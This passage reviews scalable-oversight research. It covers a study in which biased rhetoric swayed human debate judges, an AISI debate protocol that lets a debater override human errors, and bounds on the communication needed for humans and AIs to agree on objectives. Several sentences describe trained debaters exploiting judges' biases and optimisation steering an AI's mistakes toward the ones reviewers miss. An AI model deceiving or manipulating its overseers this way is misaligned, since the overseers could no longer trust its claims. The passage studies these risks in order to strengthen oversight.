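Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric can cause such errors. They used AI to write 68 debates about four detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, they rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to exploit a bias, by making them longer, adding jargon, using logical fallacies or planting an idea early. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side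 (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). They rewrote the right side as often as the wrong one, so this advantage did not come from being right. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant on its own.

Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. But training would select for persuasive tricks in much the same way. A more serious limitation is that the opponent's text was not changed to answer the rewritten arguments. The experiment therefore shows that slanted rhetoric can sway people who have read both sides, but not whether it would still work if the opponent pointed it out.

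An opponent's objections help only if the judge checks them. The judge in the theorems always makes the one check that matters. But in the two pairings of AI models where Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from debate, the judge's rate of checking fell by tens of percentage points after a critic spoke.

Trained systems may also find the judge's weak points without anyone intending it. According to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), optimisation shifts an AI's mistakes towards the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch. A judge's low error rate on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence that it would be accurate on the questions trained debaters would put to it.

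### Letting Bob overrule people

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes a debate that tolerates some systematic errors. The post assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, although nobody knows which ones.

1. Bob chooses a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of all questions.
2. Alice and Bob hold the debate. Whenever the judge asks people a question from Bob's set, he may replace their answer with any answer he likes.

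If Alice's claim is false, Bob can correct exactly the answers that people get wrong, so he does as well as he would with a judge who never made mistakes. If her claim is true, she wins only if her argument still holds after Bob falsifies every answer he is allowed to change. With unlimited debaters, Alice can therefore win exactly when she has an argument robust to an ε-fraction of errors. Chen and colleagues similarly require computations with one prover to tolerate wrong answers, and Li and colleagues have Alice lose if her argument is too sensitive.

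Bob's set may be far too large to write down, so the post uses an idea from cross-examination. The judge keeps a copy of Bob from before the debate, called Cliff, and asks Cliff whether to allow an override on each question, resetting him every time. The judge can check that Cliff doesn't allow too many overrides by also asking him about randomly drawn questions. But Cliff hasn't heard the debate when he decides which questions people get wrong, so his task may be very hard.

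The protocol also depends on which questions are used to measure the error rate ε. If ε is measured on the questions people normally face, debaters could steer towards a strange kind of question that is rare among them but that people nearly always get wrong. People's error rate might then be 0.1% in ordinary life and 90% in the debates. If ε is instead measured on the questions that trained debaters bring to the judge, the developer can observe those questions but still has to assume that people answer most of them correctly.

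A commenter on the post raised a strong objection to the first option. Bob sees the claim before he chooses his set. The questions relevant to one contract are a negligible fraction of everything people could be asked, so he can overrule all of them, and an honest Alice loses. Under the second option, Bob can't overrule everything, but people may well be wrong on more than a fraction ε of the questions. Nobody has shown how to choose a range that avoids both problems.

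It is also unclear how to set ε when nobody knows the true answers. One suggestion in reply was to compare people's ordinary answers with more accurate ones from larger teams with more time and expertise. Another was to raise ε until debate stops being useful for the task, then lower it slightly. That would set ε by whether debate remains useful, and the resulting value may not be safe.

### Agreeing on many objectives

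A person may also have to tell an AI what people want. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) asks how much communication this takes when the humans and AIs are rational and cooperative and have unlimited computing time. There are N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives, each of which gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages until, for each objective, their expected scores differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ.

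Nayebi proves a lower bound for the worst case. For some objectives and starting beliefs, any protocol needs a number of bits of at least the order of

M · N² · log(1/ε)

In the hard example with one person and one AI, each holds a random number that the other knows nothing about, and the objective is the average of the two. To agree on it, they must exchange at least log₂((1 − δ)/(2ε)) bits. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, this is log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits per objective. Five objectives, such as honesty and privacy, require about 27 bits, and a million require 5.5 million bits, roughly the amount of text in a long novel. The bound is therefore small unless there are astronomically many objectives, as there would be if every possible situation needed its own. Nayebi concludes that developers should aim for a small set of values that people can agree on.

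The factor N² is doubtful for large groups, because the proof adds up the bits that each pair of agents needs, but one message can serve many pairs. In Nayebi's example with 100 agents, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the sum over pairs is about 27,000 bits for one objective. Each agent could instead send a rounded number to a coordinator, who sends back the total. This would take about 2,800 bits. This calculation is not in the paper, and it doesn't affect the case of one person and one AI.

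Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, adds a stronger bound of the order of

M · N² · (D · ν + log(1/ε))

Here D is the number of possible states and ν measures how far apart the agents' beliefs are at the start. If describing a state takes 100 bits, D is 2^100, and agreement on even a single objective may be infeasible. But this bound covers only protocols in which each message changes beliefs gradually and the agents first build a shared set of starting beliefs. The paper also gives an example in which two agents with limited computing power could need far more steps to agree than there are atoms in the universe. That figure is an upper bound for one protocol, so it doesn't show that agreement has to take so long.

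Agreement is also a different goal from proof. Nayebi's agents report honestly and succeed once their expectations match, even if those expectations are wrong. A judge in a proof protocol has to reach the right answer even when a prover lies, but doesn't have to share the prover's beliefs. Debaters never have to agree, although the 2025 version treats debate as the special case in which two provers agree exactly (ε = 0). As ε approaches 0, the lower bound grows without limit, yet a judge can settle the odd-or-even debate by reading 23 bits. The bounds therefore concern how much people must tell an AI about their values, and they don't limit which of its claims a judge can check.
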